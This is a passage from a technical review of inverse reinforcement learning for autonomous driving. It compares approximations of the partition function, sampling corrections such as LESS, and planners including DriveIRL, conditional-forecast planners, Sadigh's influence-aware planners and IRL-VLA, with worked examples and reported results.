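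and the log-likelihood of the recorded drive, $R(u) - \log Z$, is approximately

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}g^{T}A^{-1}g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|A| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The reward of the drive itself, $R(u)$, cancels out. The first term penalises weights under which the driver could have done noticeably better by changing the actions slightly. The second favours weights under which small changes would have made the drive much worse.

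Suppose a merging driver chooses only one constant acceleration $a$ on the ramp. Matching the traffic's speed would take 2 m/s², but the driver also dislikes accelerating, so $R(a) = -w_s(a-2)^2 - w_c a^2$. The best acceleration is $2w_s/(w_s+w_c)$, and $A = 2(w_s+w_c)$. In three recorded merges, the driver chose 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 m/s². Their mean is 1.5, so $w_s$ must be three times $w_c$. Their variance is 0.06, and the likelihood is highest when $1/A$ equals the variance, so $w_s = 6.25$ and $w_c = 2.08$. The mean determines the ratio of the weights, and the variance determines their overall size. That size reflects how consistently the driver chooses, which $\beta$ would otherwise measure. This invented reward is exactly quadratic, so the approximation introduces no error here.

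For a real clip, most of the computation goes into solving a system of equations in $A$, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the clip's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear growth by treating the car's dynamics as linear near the recorded path.

Levine and Koltun's method only needs demonstrations to be locally optimal. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In a simulated navigation task, they trained on paths that no small change could improve, although better paths existed. Their method still recovered rewards that led to the correct behaviour, while the grid-based maximum-entropy method did not, however many examples they added.

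Levine and Koltun also tested their method on human driving in a simulator with continuous control of accelerator, brakes and steering. The training data were sixteen 13-second examples of people driving aggressively, evasively or as tailgaters. The reward was a flexible non-linear function of speed, distance from the lane centre and position relative to other cars. The table compares drives planned with the learned rewards against human drives kept out of training. "Behind" and "in front" mean within two car lengths of another car.

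| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time behind | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun call the two sets of figures similar, and the speeds are almost identical for the aggressive and evasive styles. But the learned tailgater exaggerates the person's style, driving 18 km/h slower than the person did and never getting in front of another car.

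Recorded traffic suits the method less well than these deliberate demonstrations. Wu and colleagues doubt that natural driving data is even near-optimal, particularly when nobody knows in advance which features drivers care about. If a recording lies far from any peak, the quadratic extrapolates to a peak that may not exist.

A recorded drive can even lie at a low point of the reward. Suppose the merging car is on course to reach the merge point at the same moment as the through car. Speeding up and slowing down would both raise the reward, so the reward curves upwards in that direction. The approximation then grows away from the recorded drive instead of falling off like a bell curve, and its integral is infinite. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that curves the reward downwards equally in all directions. They double its weight until the reward curves downwards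 in every direction around every recorded drive, then gradually reduce it to zero during the fit. Reducing it too fast makes the calculation unstable. The real features also need usable derivatives, so a collision flag that jumps from 0 to 1 is a poor choice.

For merges, the most damaging limitation of the Laplace approximation is that it leaves out options far from the recorded trajectory. Suppose the driver yielded, and the reward has two equally wide peaks, one for yielding and one for passing. Under one set of weights, yielding scores −3 and passing scores −5, so the exact model gives yielding a probability of 88%. Under another set, yielding still scores −3 but passing scores −1, so the probability of yielding is 12%. The recording should therefore strongly favour the first set. But if the slope and curvature around the yielding trajectory are the same in both, the Laplace approximation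 gives them the same likelihood, because it covers only trajectories near the recorded one and so doesn't take into account that the driver yielded rather than passed.

Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method treats every example as only locally optimal, so older methods can learn more from the same recording when the driver really did compare all the options. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extended their approximation to two agents with separate rewards.

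### Letting the best trajectory stand for all of them

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard took a blunter approach in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), which Wu and colleagues used as a baseline. For the current weights, an optimiser finds the trajectory $\xi^*$ with the highest reward, and that trajectory replaces the whole integral:

$$Z \approx e^{R(\xi^*)}, \qquad \nabla L \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\phi(\xi_i) - \phi(\xi_i^*)\big).$$

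The gradient has the same form as before, with the best trajectory's features in place of the expected features. Any good motion planner can find that trajectory. A planner that searches widely can also find a trajectory that passes when the human yielded, which the Laplace approximation can't.

The method assumes that drivers are so close to perfect that nearly all the probability sits on the best trajectory. The drivers in the three ramp merges don't meet this assumption. Averaged over the recordings, $a^2$ is 2.31 and $(a-2)^2$ is 0.31, where $a$ is the acceleration. A single acceleration would have to be 1.52 to match the first average and 1.44 to match the second, so no single trajectory reproduces both, and the gradient never reaches zero while the weights are positive.

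The approximate log-likelihood also allows Ng and Russell's degenerate solution, in which every weight is zero. It equals the average reward of the recorded drives minus the reward of the best possible ones, so it can't be positive, and zero weights give it its maximum value of zero. Another constraint is needed to keep the weights from shrinking to zero, such as fixing their total size. In the ramp example, fixing $w_s + w_c$ recovers the ratio of 3 to 1, and fixing $w_s$ alone gives about 3.2 to 1.

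When passing and yielding score almost the same, the method uses only the higher-scoring one. A small change in the weights can then switch $\xi^*$ from one to the other, which makes the gradient jump. The method is also slow because each weight update requires a new optimisation for every demonstration.

### Sampling drivable trajectories

Wu and colleagues return to a sum, but over trajectories that a car could plausibly drive:

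$$Z \approx \sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{R(\tau_m)}.$$

Choosing steering and acceleration values at random would produce trajectories that nearly all swerve off the road. Wu and colleagues therefore use a motion planner to generate the $K$ trajectories $\tau_m$ in steps.

1. *Paths.* The planner lays out points on the road and searches for chains of them that lead to the goal without a collision. It allows for moving cars by blocking the space they are predicted to sweep through. Each chain behaves like an elastic band: neighbouring points pull on each other, obstacles push the chain away and lane centres attract it. The planner keeps chains on which these forces stay below a threshold. The three forces have equal weight, to avoid building in a preference for, say, smooth paths over central ones.
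2. *Smoothing.* The chains consist of straight pieces with corners, which no car can follow. A pure-pursuit controller, which keeps steering towards a point a little further along the path, turns them into curves that a vehicle can drive.
3. *Speeds.* For each path, the planner computes the fastest speed profile that respects the car's limits on acceleration and braking, then generates variations around it with cubic polynomials. When two cars are heading for the same point, it does this once for passing and once for yielding.

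The sum includes separate speed profiles for yielding and passing, so a recorded yield counts against weights that favour passing. Because the samples don't depend on the weights, Wu and colleagues generate them once, in about a minute for the entire training set, and reuse them for every update.

The planner's design also determines which alternatives the model includes. Wu and colleagues centre the speeds on the fastest profile because they believe people tend to drive that way. If a driver approaches an empty roundabout slowly, the planner might generate few similar samples, and the fit would then compare the slow approach mostly with faster ones.

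Such a sampler also produces more trajectories of some kinds than others. The usual statistical remedy is importance sampling, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the way to estimate $Z$ when an exact calculation is out of reach. If the sampler generates trajectory $\tau$ with probability density $q(\tau)$, then

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R(\tau_m)}}{q(\tau_m)}.$$

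A type of trajectory that appears ten times as often then counts a tenth as much each time. This requires knowing $q$, which a planner that combines graph search, a controller and polynomials doesn't provide. Mehrdad and colleagues also give each trajectory in the sum a separate weight that reflects how much it should contribute, which lets them use fewer trajectories.

Wu and colleagues use a simpler correction. They divide the range of feature values into equal bins and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. Fifty near-copies of "yield gently" then no longer outweigh three versions of "pass". However, the bins bring back a small version of the grid problem, since dividing each of six features into five parts creates 15,625 bins, most of which will probably be empty.

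### How the methods compared

Wu and colleagues tested all three methods on their roundabout recordings. They trained on 80 free-driving trajectories and 150 interacting pairs, and kept another 33 trajectories and 83 pairs for testing. They then applied the trained models, without refitting, to merges on roads with a different layout. Position errors are averages in metres, and log-likelihoods closer to zero are better.

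| | Sampling | Laplace | Best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position error, driving freely** | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| – on unseen roads | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| **Position error, interacting** | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| – on unseen roads | 0.072 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| **Log-likelihood, driving freely** | −239 | −662 | −399 |
| – on unseen roads | −400 | −1,154 | −473 |
| **Log-likelihood, interacting** | −516 | −595 | −802 |
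| – on unseen roads | −572 | −621 | −871 |
| **Training time, driving freely** | 6 min | 60 min | 1,800 min |
| **Training time, interacting** | 5 min | 90 min | 1,260 min |

Sampling came first in every row, and also beat guided cost learning, a neural-network baseline that had little data to train on. The clearest gain is in speed, since sampling took five or six minutes and repeated optimisation took 21 to 30 hours. A slow method also makes careful checks impractical, such as refitting with and without each feature. The exact times depend on how well Wu and colleagues implemented the competing methods, but programming alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 200 times or more.

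The accuracy results are more mixed. In free driving, sampling's error was two centimetres lower than the Laplace approximation's, but both methods' errors varied by more than that between trajectories. In interactive driving, sampling halved the error. The Laplace approximation should do worst there because passing and yielding are separate peaks in the trajectory distribution, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that the Laplace fit was sensitive to noisy data and the choice of features, and that computing the Hessian caused numerical problems.

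The error of 6.6 centimetres in predicting a human driver comes from a constrained test. The alternatives shared the recorded drive's starting point and goal, and the interacting clips covered only the period when the two cars affected each other. Prediction is much harder when only each vehicle's route is known. In that setting, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* that a calibrated game was 0.93 metres more accurate than Wu and colleagues' method in cross-validation.

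The likelihoods favour the sampling method by construction. To score a test trajectory $\xi$, Wu and colleagues computed

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{e^{R(\xi)} + \sum_m e^{R(\tau_m)}}$$

with samples $\tau_m$ from their own sampler, whichever method had produced the weights. Their own training procedure maximises almost the same expression on the training data. The other two methods never saw samples of this kind. The score also depends on the overall size of the weights as well as their ratios. Laplace takes that size from the scatter close to each recorded drive, so it can score badly on a broad set of alternatives even if its trade-offs between speed and comfort are right. A fairer test would score every method on alternatives from a different planner. Until someone runs one, the position errors are better evidence than the likelihoods.

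Resampling from the bins improved the likelihood from −259 to −239 for free driving and from −557 to −516 with interaction. It also cut the position error for free driving from 26 to 21 centimetres. With interaction, the position error rose slightly, to 7.2 centimetres. This increase is probably noise, since the error was 6.6 centimetres in the main comparison, which should use the same version of the method.

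### The alternatives change the answer

Sampling several similar trajectories affects the inferred preferences as well as the predictions. Suppose a driver brakes gently in seven merges out of ten and hard in the other three. Let $w$ be the penalty on hard braking, with gentle braking scoring zero. If the sampler produces one trajectory of each kind, the best fit is $w = 0.85$. If it produces three gentle versions and one hard one, the model expects a driver with no preference to brake gently 75% of the time. This driver does so only 70% of the time, so the fitted penalty is −0.25, and the driver appears to prefer hard braking. With three hard versions and one gentle one, the same recordings give a penalty of 1.95.

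Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices depend on the number of similar options. Participants in an online study picked a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one route on each side, 47.5% went left. A different group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. In this group 41% went left, while the standard model predicted 23%. The paper's alternative model, LESS, treats similar routes almost as one option and predicted no change from 47.5%. The data differed significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from that of LESS. However, the second group had only 37 people, and choosing a line on a screen is very different from merging into traffic.

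LESS divides a trajectory's exponentiated reward by the density of similar trajectories around it:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}.$$

The similarity $s$ is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as their features differ more. Bobu and colleagues explain that without this division, a demonstration in a crowded region has too little influence on the learned reward, because many alternatives with nearly the same reward add to $Z$, while one in a sparse region has too much. In one of their simulations, two demonstrations that passed close to an obstacle lay in a crowded region, and the standard model gave them almost no weight compared with the rest. It happened to reach the right answer, but it would have been just as confident in a wrong one if the crowding had been the other way round.

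Bobu and colleagues then tested how much the inferred result depends on which alternatives are sampled. Twelve people guided a robot arm through household tasks, such as carrying a mug without passing over a laptop. For each demonstration, the researchers repeated the inference with ten different sets of sampled alternatives, at sizes from 10 to 1,000. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard model with up to 100 samples, and the difference disappeared at 300. When all twelve people's demonstrations were pooled, LESS was less consistent than the standard model. Their explanation is that a large pool nearly always contains a few demonstrations in sparse regions, and these dominate the standard model's result every time. This consistency does not guarantee accuracy, and they leave open which model is better for pooled data.

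Driving studies usually pool their data, so this matters when choosing a method. Wu and colleagues cite Bobu and colleagues as the reason for their bins, and their improved likelihoods are evidence that the correction can help with 80 or 150 pooled demonstrations. But an even spread of samples depends on which quantity is divided into equal bins. If accelerations run from 0 to 3 m/s², equal bins of acceleration put 43% of the samples above 1.7 m/s², while equal bins of squared acceleration, the feature that Wu and colleagues use, put 68% above it. The second set makes the same driver look more averse to acceleration. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of distance between trajectories may not be the best one.

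More samples reduce random error, but they do not correct a biased sampler, and they take more time. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a study of how drivers signal their intentions through their movements, generates $35 \times 33 \times 33 = 38{,}115$ three-second trajectories for each scene from the NGSIM recordings. Each training pass takes 18 seconds, so 500 passes take about two and a half hours.

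### Sampling in work since 2025

Recent studies that learn rewards for continuous control mostly sample alternative trajectories. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded traffic from the Automatum dataset. It groups drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious by how closely and how fast they approach the car ahead, and fits one reward to each group. The sampled alternatives are polynomial curves, fourth order along the road and fifth order across it, that start from the same state as the recorded car. These curves are smooth and take little computation to generate, but the published formula sums over them without correcting for areas where they are bunched together.

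The study goes further than most by training simulated drivers on the learned rewards, with continuous acceleration and steering, and letting them interact. In a generalisation test, about 91% of the vehicles reached their goals, 2% left the road and 7% collided. The share reaching their goals was more than 20 percentage points higher than with earlier approaches. The collision rate is still far higher than in human traffic, and the result doesn't show how much of it comes from the learned rewards and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed.

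*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) deals with the sampling bias by using the same sampler for learning and planning. The vehicles are powered chairs in office corridors, so the speeds and risks are much lower than on a road. Ten pairs of people drove side by side while talking, for 409 minutes in total. At each sampled moment, the vehicle's planner generates the candidate motions it would have considered, and the one closest to the person's motion over the next three seconds counts as the person's choice. The learned weights are those that maximise the probability of these choices.

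If this planner generates too many gentle manoeuvres, the fit accounts for this, and the weights are right for choosing from the same skewed set later. The drawback is that the weights are specific to that planner. An engineer who changes how it generates candidates should refit them, and comparing them with weights from another vehicle makes little sense.

In the recordings, people spent nearly all their time at cruising speed, but the planner also has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Morales and Ferreri drew a quarter of their 900 samples from moments below 0.6 m/s, because otherwise the data would have contained no evidence about how heavily to penalize standing still. They checked the weights by leaving out one pair at a time and refitting. The left-out drivers' choices had an average rank of 0.898, or roughly the top tenth of the candidates.

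In 48 simulated runs, no vehicle hit a wall or a cone, with the help of a separate safety layer that the learned reward can't override. The vehicles also kept a formation suitable for conversation more of the time than human pairs did (61% to 69% among obstacles, compared with 34% to 36%). The people alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding farther apart side by side, while the planner kept the vehicles in one formation.

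## Planning a manoeuvre with a learned reward

Morales and Ferreri's powered chairs use a learned reward to choose their movements in the usual way. The planner generates a set of possible trajectories, scores each one with the reward function and starts to follow the best. A moment later it discards the rest of that trajectory and plans again from the new situation. The vehicle's behaviour therefore depends on the reward, but also on which trajectories the planner generates, which ones it rules out before scoring, and its predictions of how other drivers will move over the next few seconds.

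### DriveIRL in Las Vegas

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner that the company Motional used to drive a car on the Las Vegas Strip. They call it the first learned planner to use IRL to drive in dense city traffic.

In a typical scene, DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the planned route. Each has a constant acceleration between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s² (moderate speeding up), and a curve that returns the car to the centre of its lane. A safety filter removes some, and a neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest. Its inputs include the time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the largest jerk and sideways acceleration, and how closely the trajectory keeps to the speed limit. The network turns each input into a score and sums the scores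 with learned weights.

Phan-Minh and colleagues trained DriveIRL on 182,032 clips of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, about 556 hours. They removed clips with lane changes because they mainly wanted good adaptive cruise control. DriveIRL therefore learned to follow a lane and keep its distance in traffic where other drivers cut in, but not to merge.

They fitted the network with the maximum-entropy model, treating the candidate closest to the human's drive as the human's choice. When they used the human's actual trajectory instead, the comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55. Real human trajectories differ from the generated ones in ways unrelated to good driving, and the planner never has them as options when it is driving. When the filter was not applied before picking the closest candidate, the network sometimes learned from an unsafe example, and its collision rate rose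 from 0.001 to 0.036.

For the main test, DriveIRL drove through 3,000 unseen ten-second scenes. Its position changed with its decisions, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. Deviation from the human's drive is an average distance in metres plus a penalty for heading errors.

| Planner | Deviation from human | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
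| DriveIRL with filter | 2.20 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 2.35 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 |
| Intelligent driver model | 4.48 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 3.96 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 |

The learned score made the car drive much more like the human than the intelligent driver model did. Its safety advantage over that model was small until the filter was added. The replay makes all the planners look somewhat more dangerous than they are, because a recorded car will hit the planned car from behind if the planned car brakes earlier than the human did. The simulation also exaggerates jerk, so the comfort scores are probably too low.

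On the Strip, a trained operator sat ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it, such as at construction zones. The distances are too short to show that the filter made the difference. Even if the rate of undesired behaviour had stayed the same, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of none on the second drive.

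### What a safety filter guarantees

DriveIRL's filter applies only one rule, which is to reject a candidate trajectory if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. To predict the gap, the filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s², and that DriveIRL's car follows the candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s².

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the candidate holds that speed. The car ahead would stop in 32 metres. DriveIRL's car would cover 15 metres in the first second and about 50 more while braking, because the rule also limits how quickly its braking builds up. The candidate passes only if the gap is at least 35 metres. If both cars were travelling at 5 m/s, a gap of about 10 metres would be enough.

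As long as the car ahead brakes no harder than the rule assumes, the car behind can always stop safely, whatever the neural network outputs. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² instead, it stops in 16 metres, and the car behind has to brake harder than the rule assumed. The rule covers only the vehicle ahead, so it does not protect against a car approaching from the side.

Planners that optimise a trajectory directly can include a similar rule as a constraint. With a cost function $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, the problem becomes

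$$\min_{\xi}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\xi,\hat\xi_j) \geq d_{\min} \;\text{ for every nearby vehicle } j,$$

where $\hat\xi_j$ is the predicted trajectory of vehicle $j$ and $d$ is the smallest distance between the two. IRL supplies the weights $w$, and an engineer fixes $d_{\min}$. This separation is useful because engineers can refit the weights to a different driver without weakening the constraint. In the hand-made rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, enough progress could make up for a crash. Here no saving in time can justify a trajectory that breaks the limit.

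The guarantee holds only if other drivers move as predicted. If they don't, the real distance can be smaller than $d_{\min}$. If a car cuts in closer than $d_{\min}$, no trajectory satisfies the constraint, so the planner needs a fallback such as emergency braking.

A fixed constraint doesn't make the driving considerate either. Suppose the cost of following at a gap of $g$ metres is $0.1g + w_c e^{-g/5}$, where the first term penalises falling behind and the second, with weight $w_c$, penalises closeness. With $w_c = 10$, the best gap is 15 metres. With $w_c = 0.5$, the best gap is zero, so the car follows at the minimum distance the constraint allows. If that minimum is 1.5 metres, it would alarm most drivers. A fitted closeness weight can easily be too low, as it probably was in the roundabout study by Wu and colleagues.

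### Forecasts that depend on the plan

DriveIRL predicts other cars with the intelligent driver model and assumes that pedestrians keep a constant velocity. For merging, a planner also needs to predict how the through driver will respond to each option. If it assumes the through car will hold its speed whatever happens, it will predict a collision when merging ahead of it, even when the driver would have made room.

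*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that makes a separate forecast of nearby traffic for each candidate manoeuvre. The planner combines ten target speeds with up to three lanes to produce 10 to 30 candidates, each five seconds long. For each candidate, a neural network predicts three possible futures for up to ten nearby road users and assigns each future a probability. A linear cost function then scores the candidate on seven features: deviation from the speed limit, acceleration, jerk, sideways acceleration, headway, distance to cars alongside, and predicted collisions.

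In one test scene, the car meets another at a junction without traffic lights. The network predicts that the other car will go first if the candidate plan is to stop, and that it will yield if the plan is to continue at speed. Giving the network the car's own future trajectory made its predictions about 10% more accurate.

The network has to learn these responses from recordings in which each driver carried out only one plan. Suppose drivers usually go ahead only after the through driver has waved them on. The network then learns that other cars yield when someone goes ahead, although the wave caused both. An automated car that goes ahead without a wave will meet drivers who don't intend to yield. The network's input includes the previous two seconds of movement, which helps when the other driver has already slowed down, but it doesn't include gestures.

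Huang, Liu and colleagues, who developed the planner, also report the opposite error. When a candidate manoeuvre is unlike anything in the training data, the model may predict that other cars will hit the autonomous car without reacting to it. The planner then rejects the manoeuvre, which is safe but could make the car too cautious.

The researchers fitted the cost weights to 10,564 clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested the planner on 2,246 more. They call the demonstrations human driving, but took them all from the vehicle that the dataset labels as the self-driving car, because it never drove aggressively or unsafely. Software may have driven that car some of the time, in which case the weights partly reflect the preferences of Waymo's engineers.

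The table compares the planner's choices with what the recorded car did. Final position error is the distance between the two after five seconds.

| Method | Final position error | Correct speed decision | Correct lane decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, linear cost | 2.78 m | 95.4% | 90.1% |
| Conditional forecasts, neural-network score | 2.91 m | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| Neural network choosing speed and lane | 5.66 m | 91.1% | 85.6% |
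| Hand-written driving rules | 7.59 m | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The first two methods have an advantage on position error, because it is measured on the closest of their three highest-scoring trajectories, while the other two methods produce only one. Comparing the first two methods with each other is fairer, and shows that a weighted sum of seven features did about as well as a neural network. An engineer can also read the sum's weights. Learned weights also beat weights tuned by an expert.

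Replacing the forecasts with the other cars' real future movements made little difference to the choices. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the coarse set of candidates and to a linear cost that cannot fully capture how people judge a situation. A complete planning cycle takes under 400 milliseconds when the computer processes all the candidates together, fast enough for up to two decisions a second.

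The planner never controlled a car, even in simulation. The test therefore measures how accurate the forecasts are when the car does what the recorded car did, but not whether other drivers would respond as predicted if it did something else. Conditional forecasts are meant for that second case, so the most important part of the design remains untested.

### Planning through another driver's response

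A learned reward can also represent the other driver. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that assumes the other driver is maximising a reward of their own and predicts how that driver would respond to each action the car might take.

Let $u_R$ be the car's planned actions, $u_H$ the person's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their rewards over a short horizon. Starting from state $x_0$, the person's best response is

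$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H),$$

and the car chooses

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big).$$

This is a leader-follower game in which the car always leads. Sadigh (2017) justifies this in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the dissertation that sets out the method in full, by arguing that a full game between the car and the person would be too hard to solve in real time and that people don't compute equilibria in everyday tasks. The model assumes that the person can see what the car is about to do and will not try to influence it in return. Sadigh accepts that this would fail with an adversarial driver.

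To improve its plan, the car needs to know how the person's response changes when its own actions change. There is no formula for $u_H^*$, but at the person's best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

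Suppose the car has pulled in front of a driver and brakes by an amount $b$, and the driver brakes by $h$. The driver dislikes braking, but dislikes closing in on the car even more, so $R_H = -h^2 - 3(b-h)^2$. The formula gives $-(-8)^{-1}\times 6 = 0.75$, so the driver brakes three quarters as much as the car. Now suppose the car's reward is $R_R = 2h - b^2$, which increases when the driver brakes and decreases when the car does. If the planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, $h$ doesn't depend on $b$, so the car doesn't brake. If the planner takes the driver's response into account, it maximises $1.5b - b^2$. The car then brakes by 0.75, and the driver by about 0.56.

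Sadigh learned the human reward from people driving in a simulator, using Levine and Koltun's method, and applied the same reward to everyone. The other cars in those demonstrations followed fixed routes, which also causes problems when the aim is to learn how people interact.

Ten licensed drivers then took part in a study with a steering wheel, pedals and a simple overhead view of the road. In the control condition, the car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, Sadigh added a term for an effect on the person, and the planner found its own way to produce it:

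- To make the person slow down, the car merged in front of them. Their speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (p < 0.0001).
- To make the person change lanes, the car blocked two of the three lanes. People moved significantly further in the intended direction, both to the left (p < 0.0001) and to the right (p < 0.001).
- To make the person go first at a junction, the car backed up slightly. Significantly more people went first (p < 0.0001).

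Nobody programmed these manoeuvres. People's speed changed in the intended direction, but less than that of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The study is good evidence that a rough model of a driver is enough to influence real people in a simulator, though it didn't measure whether they minded.

A single reward fits poorly when some drivers are less alert than others. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extends the method so that the car estimates what type of driver it is dealing with. The car keeps a probability for each type and gets extra reward for reducing its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If both types would respond to normal driving in the same way, the car can't tell them apart by driving normally. But if it edges towards the driver's lane, and 80% of attentive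 drivers would brake but only 20% of distracted ones, then seeing the driver brake raises the probability of "attentive" from 50% to 80%.

In a second simulator study, eight people either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone while driving. The autonomous car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept forward at a junction. This identified their state significantly better than passive observation did, and the car backed off when drivers seemed distracted. Sadigh modelled distracted drivers by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward, rather than by learning a reward from distracted drivers. The dissertation also reports that the car's basic reward was not safe enough, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the person or collided with them.

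### Whether influencing drivers is socially compatible

All driving influences other people, and human drivers also edge forward to see whether someone will let them in. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on how much it burdens the other person and whether they can understand it. Cutting in front of someone to slow them down is not socially compatible as defined here, because it forces them to react without benefiting them. Backing up to let someone go first is easier to defend if nobody is behind the car. Braking in front of a driver to find out whether they are looking at their phone is most dangerous when they are, because they are then least able to respond.

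*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, describes the resulting actions as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how these actions feel to the other driver. Twenty people drove in pairs through highway merges in virtual reality. In half of the trials, a version of Sadigh's planner controlled the other car, but the participants were told that they were always driving with each other.

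The planner did reasonably well by the usual measures. It was involved in collisions in 11 of 400 trials, compared with 3 of 400 between two people. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance, since two equally safe drivers would produce a split at least this uneven only about 6% of the time.

The participants' experience was worse. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them which were automated. One called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless", and another said that one automated car didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. Seven responded by driving more cautiously, and five by trying to get ahead.

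The implementation may explain some of this. Scarì and colleagues changed the model of the car's motion and had to retune the reward weights. Participants complained of skidding and abrupt changes of speed, which a smoother controller might avoid, and the simulator had no rear-view mirrors. The study shows that a planner can complete merges about as well as a person while making the other driver uneasy, but given these problems it can't show that people object to being influenced.

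*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three cars at ambiguous junctions in a virtual-reality simulator: one always yielded, one never yielded, and one adjusted to the other driver's behaviour according to familiar social norms. Drivers had better experiences with the adaptive car. This suggests that the fault in the leader-follower planner is that it always leads, when a human driver would sometimes follow.

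A car that maximises only its own reward will use any influence it has over other drivers for its own benefit. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) instead includes the other driver's reward in the car's objective, with a "selfishness factor" that sets the balance between the two rewards.

### Reward models for end-to-end driving

Some recent systems use a reward model to train a driving policy in advance, so the car doesn't need to score candidates on the road. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) do this with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. They first train it to imitate human driving, then train a second network as a reward model and use its scores to improve the driving model by reinforcement learning. Using the reward model avoids running a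 slow simulator for every trial.

The reward model in IRL-VLA learns to reproduce scores from NAVSIM, a rule-based simulator that measures collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, progress and comfort, among other things. NAVSIM's designers chose these measures and their weights, so despite the method's name, the reward is not a driver's preference inferred from behaviour. Human recordings provide some of the trajectories to score, but a trajectory doesn't score higher because a human chose it. The method is closer to compressing a hand-made reward into a fast network than to the IRL methods described above, and it inherits any mistakes in that reward.

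The gain from the reward model was small. All scores below are out of 100.

| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Staying on the road | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |

The car made much more progress and became slightly less safe, a trade that raises the score under the benchmark's weights. Extended comfort fell by 3.6 points. Jiang and colleagues left only this measure out of the reward model, because computing it takes two simulations per scene.

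Jiang and colleagues tried three settings for how strongly the model should keep imitating humans during reinforcement learning. The overall scores were 73.4, 73.9 and 74.9. The first two are worse than imitation alone, and the half-point gain from the third could easily be chance, since there were only 136 test scenes. The other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the car, even though the paper describes the evaluation as closed-loop, so the scores don't measure how human drivers would respond to it.

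## Rewards that count other drivers' interests

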